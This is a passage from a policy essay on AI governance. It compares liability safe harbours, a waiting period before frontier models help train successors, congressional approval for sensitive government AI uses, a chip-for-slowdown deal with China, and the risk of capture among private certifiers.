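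Bills pending in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont when Fryc wrote would require more. A developer would be safe from product liability lawsuits only if it tested and audited its system and sent the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would describe the training data, the risks the developer had foreseen and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is much closer to the penalty default in *Hadley*, because a developer that doesn't disclose this information bears the full liability. The bills still use "industry best practices" as the standard for most of this work, and developers largely set those practices themselves.

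Most of the bills do not make clear who decides whether a standard is good enough. A New York bill would let the state attorney general name acceptable standards. Under the other bills, a developer might learn only in court, after someone had been hurt, that it had followed the wrong one. That uncertainty makes the protection less valuable, so developers have less reason to earn it.

Fryc explains that courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, even where no statute mentions them. A developer that disregards the NIST framework may therefore find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim.

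Following the standard does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a large award either. Courts have punished manufacturers that met industry standards but rejected safer designs to save money, or that knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. A judge can therefore consider a developer's conduct beyond its formal compliance, which an automatic safe harbour would not allow. This leaves developers, including careful ones, with less certainty.

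### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

Liability applies after harm has occurred, and does little about dangers that arise inside a company before anyone outside has used the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

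The rule would apply without any new decision, unlike the European Commission's power to write common specifications, but it would also end without one. If the agency needed 120 days to test a model and failed to extend a 90-day wait, the developer could start using the model before the tests were finished. If the wait instead lasted until the agency approved the model, the developer would have a strong reason to hand over its test results early, but a slow agency could hold up a safe model for months.

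Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. It also postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved staff to security work. Those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

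The newspaper linked the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to commercial pressure. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, but a law would make its American rivals wait too. This is a good argument for a legal default, and Anthropic's choice is some evidence for it.

How much time a waiting period would gain is uncertain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

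| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their similarity adds little confidence. Lifland stresses the high uncertainty and assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

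Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could evade it by splitting a large gain across several models. If the rule applied to a gain of 10 points on some test, a developer could train three successive models that each gained 4 points without triggering a wait, although the third would score 12 points higher than the model before the first. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

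Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, and calls the 14-day promise woefully small. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

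The idea is also hard to turn into a workable law. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei's plan adds a number of days, but legislators would still have to decide how to measure capability and who would check.

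Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company was observing a waiting period, because they cannot see which model its researchers are using. California's SB 53 would not help much. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, but Institute for Law & AI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* explains that the law does not specify what the summary must cover. The duty also applies only to assessments that have been carried out, so a developer that does fewer has less to report. Amodei would require developers to give resident outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and a waiting period would probably be unenforceable without similar access.

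Even with good enforcement, a fixed waiting period is the same for careful and careless developers. A company that has already finished its safety tests when the period begins must wait as long as one that has not started them.

### Government uses that need approval from Congress

In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over how freely the government could use the company's models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* responds by proposing a default rule for the government itself.

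Congress would list sensitive activities, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military operations. Federal agencies could not use AI for these activities unless Congress had approved the particular system. The president would submit a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could use it. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately broke the ban and companies that deliberately helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve some uses in advance, including narrow AI tools and the development and testing of new systems.

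The main reason for the ban is that human officials can refuse an illegal order or report it, while a government could build an AI system that always obeyed. The institute imagines a system that searches government records and finds thousands of crimes nobody had noticed. An administration could use the system against its opponents and ignore the same offences by its allies.

At present, if Congress does nothing, the executive branch can generally go ahead. Under the ban, it would need Congress's approval, so the president would have to offer safeguards in exchange for votes. Developers would also have a reason to cooperate. If a contract were worth $200 million to a developer, and showing Congress its full test results raised the chance of approval from 20 to 50 per cent, disclosure would be worth $60 million. A developer with bad results would gain nothing by hiding them if Congress refused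 to vote without seeing them.

The institute acknowledges the objection that Congress is gridlocked and has little technical expertise. In response, it proposes a new research office for Congress, with separate staff for each party and a shared non-partisan group. The office would help members understand a system but would do less to reduce gridlock. One committee chair could hold up a useful system to win an unrelated concession, much as Rand Paul did with the cybersecurity law.

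Enforcement could also be weak, because the Justice Department is part of the executive branch, which the ban is meant to restrain. Developers might still hesitate to help with an illegal deployment, since a later administration could prosecute them. The proposal also covers only the government's use of AI, so a developer with no interest in government contracts could ignore it.

### Lifting chip restrictions in exchange for a slowdown

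American developers often argue that slowing down would let Chinese companies overtake them. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes offering to lift those restrictions if China agrees to a mutual slowdown, including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The restrictions would be a concession the United States makes to get the deal, not a means of enforcing it.

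If talks fail, the argument goes, China could still catch up despite having fewer advanced chips. It could find more efficient algorithms, with AI doing much of the research. If it accepted a ban on such research while the chip restrictions stayed, it would give up its best chance of catching up. For example, China might rate its prospects at 40 out of 100 if the race continues, 20 if it accepts the ban with the restrictions in place, and 60 if it accepts the ban and can buy chips freely. It would then agree to the ban only if the restrictions were lifted.

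Tighter restrictions may not solve the problem. If they made racing worth only 15 to China, it would do better to accept even the unequal deal. But Goldstein and Salib fear that a country facing permanent inferiority would gamble instead, perhaps by attacking chip factories in Taiwan. They also doubt that a forced agreement would last, and point to Cold War arms treaties, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal numbers of warheads.

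The United States would give up a lot. Goldstein and Salib accept that Chinese AI could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. Amodei also wants a safety agreement with China, but would keep the export controls. If Goldstein and Salib are right, those aims conflict.

They do not say what would happen if China bought the chips and then broke its promise. The United States could restore the restrictions, but this snap-back would be weaker than restoring a tariff on cars. A tariff applies to every new shipment, whereas chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years. Releasing the chips in stages, after each successful inspection, would leave the United States more to withhold. Inspections would also be harder than counting missiles was, because research on algorithms leaves few visible traces.

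This default is surprisingly favorable to American developers. If the two governments fail to agree, an American developer can continue much as before while the chip restrictions burden its Chinese competitors. Executives who sincerely want a slowdown may still support the deal, but their companies don't lose money if it fails.

### Capture, small developers and moving abroad

Private certifiers are open to capture because they depend on developers for money. Ball worries more about a single government regulator, which every affected group would lobby, and he also thinks competition among certifiers would keep costs down. To protect certifiers' independence, he suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of such people on their staff.

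These measures address personal conflicts of interest but not the certifier's dependence on its clients for income. Small companies on AIM, a London stock market, must hire a private adviser that helps to police the market's rules. Hundreds of companies need advisers, so an adviser can usually afford to lose one client. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers. If six of them used three certifiers, each certifier might lose half its income by failing one client. Before 2008, the banks selling mortgage bonds paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. The commission could remove the temptation to pass a client to keep its business by assigning developers to certifiers, but this would also remove much of the competition Ball wants.

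A voluntary scheme is easier on small developers than a compulsory one, because a firm that expects $2 million of liability can decline to spend $40 million on joining. That firm may still suffer if large customers insist on a certificate. Ball warns that rules based on a model's size or computing power gradually come to cover smaller firms as the technology gets cheaper, and would apply the rules to particular companies instead. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download cannot monitor users or withdraw a model later, so Ball suggests that they could have certifiers with separate standards.

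Strict defaults are less likely to drive developers abroad if they apply where a model is sold rather than where it is built. A company that leaves California can usually still be liable for harm in the United States if it does business there. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a scheme tied even more closely to the market, in which developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country, and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so a foreign developer would need to register to sell to them. The government could also suspend a registration to stop a dangerous model from being used.

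The waiting period is easier to escape, because a company could do the forbidden research in another country. The United States could bar the company from selling the resulting model, but only if officials could find out how the company had built it. Hadfield leaves open whether registration should cover models that a business uses only internally, the models for which the waiting period would matter most.

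Developers may also sign up for oversight without doing much to improve safety. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge private regulators by results, such as how many incidents at the companies they oversee cause injury or damage. This would work better for fraud, which happens often enough to count, than for a catastrophe that may happen once or never. A private regulator could have a perfect record for years because its clients were lucky. For rare dangers, it would need to test the models itself, without telling developers in advance which tests it would run.
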